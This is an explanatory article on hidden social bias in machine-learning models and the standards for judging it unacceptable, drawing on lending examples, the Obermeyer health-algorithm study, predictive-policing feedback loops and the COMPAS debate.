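# Hidden bias in machine-learning models and the standards for calling it unacceptable

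## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Banks use statistical models to estimate who will repay a loan. Employers use them to sort job applicants, and courts use them to estimate which defendants will be re-arrested or miss a hearing if released before trial. A model here is a rule, learned from past data, that turns facts about a person into a prediction. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), a catalogue of fairness definitions, also lists immigration detention, child-protection screening, public health and welfare eligibility among the areas where such predictions now inform decisions.

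Critics say that machine-learning models treat some groups of people worse than others. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, raised more false alarms about Black defendants than about white ones. In 2018 the press reported that a recruiting tool at Amazon had marked down women. Abeba Birhane, who traces the history of the term "algorithmic bias" in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, credits investigations like these with making the term familiar outside universities.

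In its strong form the complaint is that models carry social biases nobody can see, and that the bias has passed an acceptable level. That is really four premises:

1. Models carry social bias.
2. The bias is hidden.
3. Some standard fixes how much bias is tolerable.
4. The bias in models now in use exceeds that standard.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A lender's model might have a bias that isn't hidden, because anyone with the loan records can measure it. Another model might be kept secret, yet records obtained later could show that it treats every group alike.

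The claim makes sense only if "hidden" means hidden from particular people, such as the applicant, the loan officer or the developer, while someone else can measure the bias. If nobody could detect it, nobody could report that there was too much of it.

The idea of a tolerable level of bias also has precedent. The survey *Trustworthy AI* (2021) divides bias into acceptable and unacceptable kinds, and counts a gap between groups as acceptable when other factors can reasonably explain it. This test depends on what counts as a reasonable explanation. If no standard can settle that, the claim that models exceed the tolerable level is incomplete rather than false, because nobody has defined that level.

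One kind of objection falls outside all four premises. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a person who rejects a model's goal will not accept the model, whatever its statistics. Someone who thinks the state should jail almost nobody before trial would still object to a model that chose more fairly whom to jail. Birhane reports a related criticism from Black feminist scholars and scholars of science and technology, who argue that the term "algorithmic bias" is too abstract. They say it makes racism sound like a technical fault and obscures who is responsible.

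### Labels, scores and thresholds

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. It gathers past borrowers' records, including their incomes, debts and missed payments, and notes whether each borrower defaulted. That recorded outcome is the label, which the model is trained to predict. A learning procedure then searches for the rule that best predicts the label from the other facts.

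The rule gives each new customer a score. A score of 0.15, for example, means that about 15 in 100 applicants with that score are expected to default. The bank also needs a threshold above which it refuses the loan. The data do not determine the threshold, so somebody at the bank chooses it, normally by weighing the cost of a bad loan against the profit lost by refusing a good one.

A score describes a group of similar people, so it is hard to call any single prediction wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a score of 0.7 for reoffending, which is accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, even though the other three do not. One undeserved refusal therefore proves very little about a model, and the evidence has to come from counting outcomes across many people.

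Suppose the bank scores 100 applicants and flags those above its threshold, but lends to all 100 as an experiment to see who repays. If it refused some applicants, it would never learn whether they would have repaid. The numbers are invented.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to default | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

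Four figures come straight off the table:

- The base rate, the share of all applicants who defaulted, is 20 out of 100, or 20 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who repaid whom the model wrongly flagged: 10 out of 80, or 12.5 percent.
- The false negative rate is the share of people who defaulted whom the model missed: 5 out of 20, or 25 percent.
- Among flagged people, the share who defaulted is 15 out of 25, or 60 percent.

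Two of these figures count the same ten people, the reliable borrowers whom the model flags. They are one in eight of all reliable borrowers, which makes the model look fairly good, but four in ten of the people it flags, which makes it look worse. Both figures are correct and differ only in their denominator. Much of the public dispute over biased models comes from people choosing different denominators.

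Overall accuracy is even less informative. The model classifies 85 of the 100 applicants correctly, but a bank that flagged nobody would classify 80 correctly.

Moving the threshold changes every figure except the base rate. If the bank becomes more cautious and lowers the threshold, it might flag 18 of the 20 defaulters along with 28 of the 80 who repay. The false negative rate falls from 25 to 10 percent, the false positive rate rises from 12.5 to 35 percent, and the share of flagged people who default drops from 60 to 39 percent. The model itself hasn't changed, so a complaint about error rates may really be about where somebody set the threshold.

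Comparing studies also requires checking which outcome each one counts as "positive". Mitchell and colleagues code repayment as the positive outcome, so a borrower who would have repaid but was refused a loan is a false negative in their notation and a false positive in the table above.

### Three things "bias" can mean

Mitchell and colleagues call "biased" an overloaded word, and it has at least three common meanings. Statisticians use "bias" to mean a systematic error, in which an estimate repeatedly misses the true value in the same direction. Journalists and regulators often mean a difference in outcomes, such as a bank refusing one group more often than another. In ordinary moral speech, bias means wrongful discrimination, which is treating people worse on grounds that do not justify it.

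Any of these can occur without the other two. Imagine that the bank's applicants come from two ethnic groups, Green and Blue.

In statistics, bias means systematic error. The bank trained its model on loans from a recession, but the economy has since recovered, and people with a score of 0.20 now default only 12 percent of the time. The model overstates risk by the same amount for everyone. The two groups have the same mix of scores, so the bank refuses them at the same rate. Its estimates are biased in the statistical sense, but neither group can complain that the bank treats it worse than the other.

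A gap in outcomes can arise even when the scores are accurate. For example, a car dealer's promotion might happen to bring in many Green applicants who want loans far beyond their incomes, so that the bank refuses 30 percent of Green applicants and 20 percent of Blue ones. The bank would also refuse Blue applicants who asked for as much on the same income. This gap involves no statistical error, and it would be hard to say whom the bank has wronged.

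Discrimination can occur even when scores are accurate and refusal rates are equal. Suppose the scores are accurate and the Green applicants are, on the whole, safer borrowers. A manager who dislikes Green people sets their threshold at 0.15 and leaves the Blue threshold at 0.20, and the bank refuses 20 percent of each group. The bank refuses a Green applicant with a score of 0.17 but lends to a Blue applicant with the same score. An auditor who checked only the refusal rates would miss this difference in treatment.

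Philosophers have tried to bring the three meanings under one definition. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias neutrally as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In its employment example, women made up 7.8 percent of US aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but whether either is a moral problem depends on a further standard for how jobs ought to be distributed and on how people came to hold them.

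The standards can also conflict. Danks and London describe a model that ignores a trait because the law forbids its use, although the trait helps to predict the outcome. Leaving out the trait removes a bias relative to the legal standard but creates one relative to the statistical standard. On this account, it may be impossible for a model to be free of every kind of bias, and a charge of bias is incomplete without the standard used to judge it.

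Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, add that whether a model is biased depends on where it is used as well as on its mathematics. The same code for predicting which students will struggle could be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

Accurate data do not settle the moral question either. Mitchell and colleagues imagine perfect measurements of crime. The data would be free of statistical bias but would still record a society's injustices, including its choices about what to define as a crime.

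The appendix to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) shows that a gap between groups can come from differences in their members' profiles rather than from the model. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of an advantaged group with profile *x*, *q*(*x*) the share of a disadvantaged group with the same profile, and *f*(*x*) the true average performance of people with that profile. The gap in average performance between the groups is the sum, over all profiles, of (*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) × *f*(*x*).

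In the bank's case, suppose that 95 percent of applicants with steady incomes repay and 75 percent of those with unsteady incomes do, regardless of group. If 80 percent of the advantaged group and 60 percent of the disadvantaged group have steady incomes, their repayment rates are 91 and 87 percent. This four-point gap exists before anyone builds a model, and the paper calls it structural disadvantage. The paper attributes the rest of any disparity to the designers' choices of inputs, outcome measure and training procedure.

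The four-point gap could still be unfair, for example if employers denied the disadvantaged group steady work out of prejudice. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) defines a bias as a direct causal effect that people consider unjustified, and a disparity as a direct or indirect effect that includes a bias somewhere along the causal path. If employers discriminate and the bank then lends strictly by income, the bias is in the labour market and the resulting gap in lending is a disparity. Whether the bank has a duty to correct for it is a moral question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

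### From checklists to language models

The models in dispute range from sums that a clerk could do on paper to systems with billions of adjustable numbers.

Points-based checklists are among the simplest models. A lender might give an applicant two points for a recent default, one for less than a year in the current job and one for heavy debts, and refuse anyone with three or more. The total is the score, and three is the threshold. A regression works similarly, but a statistical procedure chooses the weights. The regression multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and, for yes-or-no outcomes, usually converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

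A decision tree instead sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their income is above a certain figure or whether they have missed any payments. Lenders and other firms often combine hundreds of trees into an ensemble, which tends to predict better but is much harder to follow. Neural networks pass the inputs through many layers of weighted sums, so no single weight has an obvious meaning.

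Large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, fit the terms above least well. An employer can ask one to rate a résumé even though nobody trained it on records of who did well in the job. Its training data may contain no label for job performance, and there may be no threshold until the employer sets one.

Mitchell and colleagues note that simple models let people see how a change in the inputs would alter the prediction and catch results that make no sense. But simple models can still be biased. Birhane observes that a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, can perform badly for some groups when the true relationship is more complicated.

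Several of the famous disputes concern tools that are much closer to checklists than to neural networks, such as pretrial point scales and traditional credit scorecards. COMPAS works from the answers to a series of questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and race is not among its inputs. The complexity of modern AI therefore can't explain these cases.

### Friedman and Nissenbaum's three sources

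The subject is older than most of the technology. Psychometricians began to study the fairness of educational tests in the 1960s. For computers, the usual starting point is *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a workshop report by Friedman, Brok and colleagues from the same year, restates its framework.

They call a computer technology biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups". The bank's recession-era model makes a systematic error, but it isn't biased by this definition because no group suffers an unfair outcome relative to another. A loan officer who turns down one Green applicant in a fit of temper acts unfairly but not systematically, so that isn't bias either. The definition is therefore narrower than the neutral one that Danks and London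 later proposed, and closer to what most people mean when they complain about bias.

Friedman and Nissenbaum then sorted biases by where they come from:

- Pre-existing bias has its roots in institutions, practices and attitudes that are usually there before the system is. It can enter without anyone intending it. The workshop report cites research from 1987 which found that designers of educational software sometimes unknowingly made programs that suited boys better than girls.
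- Technical bias arises from the design itself, including the attempt to turn human qualities into numbers. The report's example is a punch-card voting system whose layout and lengthy written directions made less educated voters more likely to spoil their ballots.
- Emergent bias appears only in use, often when the users or their values differ from those the designers had in mind. American educational games that reward competition can put pupils at a disadvantage if their culture prizes cooperation.

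The division also applies easily to machine learning. A bank's model can reproduce the prejudice of past loan officers (pre-existing bias), measure reliability by years with a single employer (technical bias), or keep scoring freelancers by rules its developers built for salaried staff (emergent bias). *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) revisited the framework in light of newer debates on fairness in machine learning, and argued that those debates could still benefit from the design tradition around it.

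The workshop report also contains an early version of the idea that some bias is tolerable. Friedman and colleagues compare freedom from bias to reliability and accuracy, ideals that may be impossible to guarantee. They say designers should be accountable for "a reasonable degree" of freedom from bias, and that others could judge negligence against that standard. They give no figure for "reasonable". The closest they come to a method is suggesting adding checks for bias to ISO 9000, a family of quality standards that requires companies to document and follow their procedures but sets no limit on how biased the finished product may be.

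## How social bias enters a model and how it can grow

Prejudice and poor measurement can enter a model's scores through the past records it learns from. The model can pick up a bias from the outcome it learns to predict, from inputs that stand in for a protected trait such as race or sex, or from having too few examples of a group. It can also go wrong because earlier decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded.

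### When the label measures the wrong thing

Many US health systems use commercial models to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these models at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

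The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for the programme, and in effect Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to reach that cut-off. At the cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

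The model did not use race as an input. The bias came from the label it was trained to predict. The hospital wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the model to predict the next year's medical spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. The paper suggests several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

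The model predicted spending almost equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared the predictions only with the recorded spending labels would have found almost nothing wrong.

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data and changed only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients that each model ranked highest.

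| Label | Black patients in the top 3 percent | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are defensible and the models predict reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

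The study's more famous figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This requires knowing how ill each patient is, which a model can only predict, so 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

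The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. The hospital's doctors, who made the final enrolment decisions, had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

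Labels in other fields have the same weakness. Arrest records depend partly on where police patrol, and supervisors' ratings depend partly on their views of women or minorities. Amazon's recruiting tool learned from the company's past hiring.

### Proxies, and what deleting a trait does

Developers often respond to a charge of bias by deleting the protected trait from the model's inputs. This may achieve little if the inputs still include a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about who belongs to which group.

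In this invented example, a bank trains a model to copy its loan officers, who refused 40 percent of 1,000 Green applicants and 10 percent of 1,000 equally reliable Blue ones. Nine in ten Green applicants live in the south of the town, and nine in ten Blue applicants live in the north. If the training data included each applicant's group, the model would learn to predict a 40 percent chance of refusal for Green applicants and 10 percent for Blue ones. The bank deletes the group labels from the data but keeps the postcodes.

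| Postcode | Green applicants | Blue applicants | Refused by the officers | Score the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 900 | 100 | 360 + 10 = 370 | 0.37 |
| North | 100 | 900 | 40 + 90 = 130 | 0.13 |

Green applicants now have an average score of 0.346 and Blue applicants 0.154. The gap is 19 points, compared with 30 originally, so using the postcode has restored nearly two thirds of the original gap. If 95 percent of each group lived on its own side of town, using the postcode would restore about four fifths. Real models use many inputs, and several weak proxies together can reveal a person's group better than a postcode can.

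Place can act as a proxy for race in policing too. PredPol, a program that many US police forces have used to decide where to patrol, uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, obtained 5.9 million of PredPol's predictions for 38 cities and counties. In 20 of them, most white residents lived in areas that the program targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four and most Latino residents in seven. So the program did not target racial groups equally, even though race was not an input. This doesn't show that its predictions were wrong, because crime may also differ between areas.

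Removing a trait from a model's inputs can also make its predictions less accurate for the people the removal is meant to protect. For example, many Green applicants might do seasonal work, miss a payment in winter and catch up in spring. Among applicants with one missed payment, 10 percent of the 200 Green ones would default, compared with 30 percent of the 800 Blue ones. A model that doesn't use group as an input gives them all a score of 0.26, because 260 of the 1,000 would default. A bank that rejects scores above 0.20 then refuses all of them, including 180 Green applicants who would have repaid. If the model had used group, it would have given the Green applicants a score of 0.10, and the bank would have lent to them.

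Recording who does seasonal work would solve the problem without using group membership, but the bank may not have that information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "aggregation bias" for this kind of error and gives the medical example of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar whose relationship to diabetes complications differs across ancestries.

### Too few examples and missing outcomes

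Most training procedures minimize the average error over all the records. If a group makes up 5 percent of the records, a 20 percent error rate within it adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate. Learning patterns that matter only for that group therefore lowers the average error only slightly.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyzed mathematically how imbalanced data can bias a model. When one group is much larger and one group's data vary more than the other's, standard training tends to produce a model close to a "stereotypical" one that neglects the minority's distinguishing features. They also proved a lower bound on the extra training needed to move past this stereotypical model. A developer who stops training when overall accuracy levels off may stop before the model has learned the minority's features.

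The usual example is the 2018 Gender Shades study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested commercial systems that classify faces. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the systems made errors on up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and on 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. It attributes this gap to training sets that developers had built from the faces easiest to find. That explanation is plausible, but testing a product from outside reveals its errors more reliably than their cause. Lenders have a related problem with applicants who have little credit history.

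A large dataset can still lack the outcomes that matter. A bank cannot learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, and an employer cannot learn how well the candidates it rejects would have worked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that it also affects predictions of reoffending, because courts can observe reoffending only among people they release.

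The resulting error can favour a group or harm it. Suppose loan officers lent to freelancers only when a relative promised to cover the debt, and nobody recorded the promise. Those freelancers nearly always repaid, so the model will rate all freelancers as safe, including those with no such relative. If the officers had refused every freelancer, the model would have no record of freelancers repaying, so the data could not correct an overestimate of their risk. Auditors also lack outcomes for people the bank turned away, so they cannot count how many would have repaid.

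### Reproduction and amplification

A model that copies a 30-point gap has reproduced the bias in its data. Bias amplification means that the gap in the model's outputs is larger than the one in the data it learned from. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for pupils who are still learning English, defines it by subtraction:

BiasAmp = Δ_model − Δ_data

Here Δ_data is the gap between two groups in the labels, and Δ_model is the gap in the model's predictions. Zero means the model reproduces the gap in the labels, a positive number means it amplifies that gap, and a negative number means it narrows it.

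Applying a threshold to the scores of the bank's postcode model can change the sign of the amplification. The officers' refusal rates differed by 30 points and the model's average scores differ by 19, so the scores narrow the gap. But if the bank refuses everyone with a score above 0.25, it refuses the whole of the south, where the officers refused 37 in 100 applicants. That means refusing 90 percent of Green applicants and 10 percent of Blue ones. The gap is then 80 points, which is an amplification of 50 points over the officers' decisions.

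A model can amplify bias only by making errors. The share of a group that it flags equals the share with the recorded outcome, plus the share wrongly flagged, minus the share missed. The gap between groups grows when these errors fall unevenly. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, the errors are undeserved high scores for fluent speakers and missed high scores for English learners. A model that predicted every label correctly would not amplify bias, but it would still reproduce any bias in the labels, which is mainly how the hospital model did harm.

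*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration that an image-labelling model can amplify social bias. Using about 60,000 photographs of 212 activities, the researchers trained a model to name the activity and the people in it. Men were 33 percent of the people cooking in the training photographs but only 16 percent in the model's answers for new ones. Averaged over all activities, the lean towards one sex grew by 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities that were more than 70 percent male or female in the training photographs. In a second dataset, of objects that appear with men or women, the average growth was 3.6 points. The model amplified the lean in only about 46 percent of the activities.

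Training for accuracy helps explain this amplification. If two thirds of cooks in the data are women and a photograph is too blurred to show the cook's gender, always answering "woman" is right 67 percent of the time, while answering "woman" for a random two thirds of such photographs is right only 56 percent of the time. Training therefore favours the first rule, which exaggerates the imbalance in the data. Zhao and colleagues countered this by requiring the model's answers overall to stay near the training proportions, which reduced the average amplification by 40.5 percent for activities and 47.5 percent for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

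Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the role of uncertainty directly. They trained a neural network to decide whether the average expression in a group of 12 faces was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups in the test were more sad. Each set of training labels leaned about 3 points towards "sad", but the labels differed in quality:

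- With otherwise correct labels, the network's answers also leaned 3 points towards "sad", so it merely reproduced the tilt.
- With labels from volunteers, who were right 63 percent of the time, the lean grew to 15 points.
- With random labels, the network called every group sad, a lean of 50 points.

Noisy labels are common in hiring and policing, so this result matters in practice. It also means a model can amplify a bias too small to notice in the data.

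Scarce data can also amplify bias through "weak" features, inputs that are only moderately informative. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) examines models that predict one class more often than it really occurs and traces some of the excess to these features. With too little data, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step, gives weak features too much importance. If more of them point towards one class than another, the small excesses add up to a bias towards that class. Choosing the inputs more carefully reduced the bias without harming accuracy and sometimes removed it entirely. The paper also shows that some other bias cannot be reduced without losing accuracy.

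In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a basic image generator roughly matched the gender proportions of its training data, which was 58 percent female, while models with more layers of abstraction exaggerated them. Enlarging a shallow model to nearly the same number of parameters as a deep one made little difference, so size alone was not the cause. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing the sampling, the procedure that turns random noise into a picture, changed how biased the pictures were even when the trained model stayed the same. An audit of an image generator therefore applies to particular sampling settings as well as to a particular model.

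*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies typically find larger biases in large language models' outputs than in the training data or the people who wrote it. It adds that models can acquire new biases, such as a preference for text written by other language models. If so, cleaning the data would not be enough to remove bias. But Glickman and Sharot's network sometimes left the same 3-point tilt unchanged and sometimes amplified it by 12 or 47 points, so amplification in one system is weak evidence of amplification in another.

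### Feedback loops in policing

A single round of training can amplify a bias, and a feedback loop can amplify it repeatedly because the model's decisions affect the data for the next round. Predictive policing is the standard example. A program sends officers to an area, they record crimes there, and those records lead the program to send officers back.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a simulated population of the city with a national health survey. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

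Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. This run had no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols did not affect the records. In a second run, they added 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever the program sent officers, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted areas and elsewhere widened steadily.

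Ensign and colleagues explained mathematically why this happens. They imagined one officer, two regions and an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn starts with red balls for region A and black balls for region B, in proportion to past recorded crime.
2. Each day somebody draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer patrols the region of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime, a ball of the same colour goes into the urn.
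4. Nobody records crime in the region the officer did not visit, and the next day's draw uses the new contents.

If the regions have identical crime rates, the long-run share of patrols in region A is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, and no amount of further patrolling will reveal that the regions are the same.

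Unequal rates produce something worse. If *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of balls and *λ*_A and *λ*_B the chances of finding a crime on a visit, the probability that the next new ball belongs to region A is

*n*_A*λ*_A / (*n*_A*λ*_A + *n*_B*λ*_B)

Suppose the crime rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, and both regions start with the same number of balls. At first, B gets 11 of every 21 new balls. This makes visits to B more likely, and those visits add still more balls for B. Ensign and colleagues proved that the process ends with every patrol in B. They also simulated two regions using rates from the Oakland data. One region had 56.7 percent of the crime and ended up with all the patrols.

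Residents' reports weaken the loop, because people can report a crime no matter where officers are. If reports and officers' own discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland region about 60 percent of patrols, close to the correct 56.7 percent. The total runaway therefore depends on using only the crimes officers discover. In the paper's simulations, PredPol's actual algorithm did worse than the urn model and still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when many reported crimes were included.

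Their remedy is to filter out some of the crimes the officer finds. If the officer spends 90 percent of days in A and 10 percent in B, the filter discards 90 percent of the crimes found in A and 10 percent of those found in B. This cancels the effect of the extra visits, and the urn settles on the true proportions. The police can apply the filter to the data without changing the program.

### What the simulations assume, and the field evidence

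Both studies depend on simplifications. In the urn model, crime rates stay fixed however often the officer visits, so patrols never deter crime. Ensign and colleagues also assume that discoveries and reports track true crime rates, and they warn that their remedy might fail otherwise. Lum and Isaac chose the 20 percent increase themselves and assumed drug crime happens roughly where drug users live.

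The choice of drug crime drew the sharpest objection. PredPol told Mic that it did not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Lum replied that drug crime was useful because health surveys offer an independent check on it, and added that any police data will be distorted if some neighbourhoods report crime more often than others (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*).

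A later simulation by Nil-Jana Akpinar and others supports the point about reporting. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation, which modelled crime in Bogotá from victims' reports. Districts where victims reported less crime received fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual level of crime. The bias could therefore lead to too little protection as well as too many patrols.

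Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Feedback made both methods more biased, but the predictive system's bias grew faster and might have overtaken the other's in a longer simulation. In some versions, feedback sent a growing share of officers to white neighbourhoods.

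The best field test is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, and chance decided whether they got the one drawn up by an algorithm or the one drawn up by a human analyst. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the shares of Black, Latino and white people arrested. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime was reported there too, and arrests per reported crime were no higher than in the analysts' areas.

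Two of the three authors had co-founded PredPol. The trial also used reported burglaries and car crime, the data least likely to cause a runaway loop, and compared the algorithm with human analysts who may have had biases of their own. It did not test whether the predictions drifted over several years. The trial is evidence that this algorithm made arrests no more unequal than the analysts did, but it does not show whether either was fair.

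Simulations show that runaway feedback can happen, but The Markup's data from ordinary use of PredPol have not yet shown it happening. The areas PredPol targeted did mirror existing patterns of arrests, which is the first part of the loop. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in those areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. Most departments would not say how officers had responded to the predictions, so nobody knows how often officers followed them. If officers mostly ignored them, the predictions could not have created a feedback loop.

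### People who learn from a biased system

A feedback loop can also include the person who uses the model. Glickman and Sharot then showed their network's answers to 50 new volunteers, who judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before they saw any answers from the network, the volunteers called 49.9 percent of the groups sad. Once they began seeing its answers, they learned its bias and applied it even in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that group. Those first answers averaged 56.3 percent sad and reached 61.4 percent in the last block of trials.

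Other volunteers saw answers from people instead of the network and showed no such drift. This was partly because the network's answers were more biased than people's, and partly because volunteers deferred to the network more, changing their minds in 33 percent of disagreements with it and 11 percent of those with a person. When the researchers presented the network as a human, its influence was weaker but did not disappear.

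Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for a financial manager, it produced images of white men 85 percent of the time. After volunteers looked at these images, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38 percent of trials, up from 32 percent before. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change.

The effect depends on the system already being biased. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced volunteers' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while a biased one pushed their estimates in the direction of its bias. The volunteers thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally.

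These were short online tasks, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasts. They also did not train a second network on the judgements of people whom the first had influenced, so their experiments do not test the argument in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that biases compound in this way from one generation of models to the next. An experienced loan officer who is accountable for losses might also resist a model's influence better than a volunteer who glances at faces for half a second.

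## What it means for bias to be hidden

A model is opaque when the people it affects, the people who use it or the people who built it cannot see why it gave a particular output. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in machine learning:

- Secrecy: a company or government agency knows how its model works and chooses not to tell anyone.
- Lack of expertise: the code may be public, but most people cannot read it.
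- Complexity: the model combines so many inputs in so many ways that even its developers cannot follow how it reaches a result.

Bias can be hidden in different ways, and each calls for a different remedy. A court can order a company to reveal a secret, and an expert witness can explain code to a jury, but neither would do much to expose bias in a large neural network. Müller (2020) writes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the programmer of such a system does not really know which patterns in the data it has used.

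Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think people often overstate how much a model's complexity keeps hidden, because developers can disclose much about even the most complex model, such as the characteristics of its training data. Deliberate secrecy worries them more. Companies defend it as protection for trade secrets, or as a precaution against applicants who would game a model if they knew its rules. Cofone and Strandburg argue that companies can also use either defence to hide a bad model.

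### COMPAS was a secret, but not a complicated one

COMPAS, the risk score in ProPublica's 2016 report, was opaque mainly because its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), treats the calculation as a trade secret. The questionnaire behind it asks, among other things, whether a defendant's parents have been to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on risk-assessment tools. The output is a score from 1 to 10.

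The company's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) quotes the formula for violent reoffending, which adds five terms: current age, age at first arrest, and subscales for past violence, education and work, and past failures to comply with supervision. Anyone with the weights and the rules for the subscales could probably calculate the score by hand.

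Much simpler models predict recidivism about as well as COMPAS. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) built one with only two inputs, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Its accuracy and bias were almost identical to those of COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* A model with seven inputs was right 66.6 percent of the time and COMPAS 65.4 percent, which is not a significant difference.

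Dressel and Farid also asked 400 online workers to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. The workers' pooled answers were right in 67 percent of cases, compared with 65.2 percent for COMPAS on the same 1,000 defendants, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

The company said that the same study had confirmed that COMPAS predicts well, in a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* also objected to the claim that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, saying that most of them measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The company seems to be right, since the documentation that Rudin and colleagues tabulated lists 26 questionnaire items behind each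 of the two reoffending scores, plus the two ages. Publishing the model would settle how many inputs it uses.

Other critics said the online workers had unfair help. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who had no ties to the company, pointed out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the descriptions contained almost only good predictors of crime, and that the workers learned after every answer whether they were right. Judges, by contrast, have to pick through irrelevant material and rarely find out whether their predictions were right.

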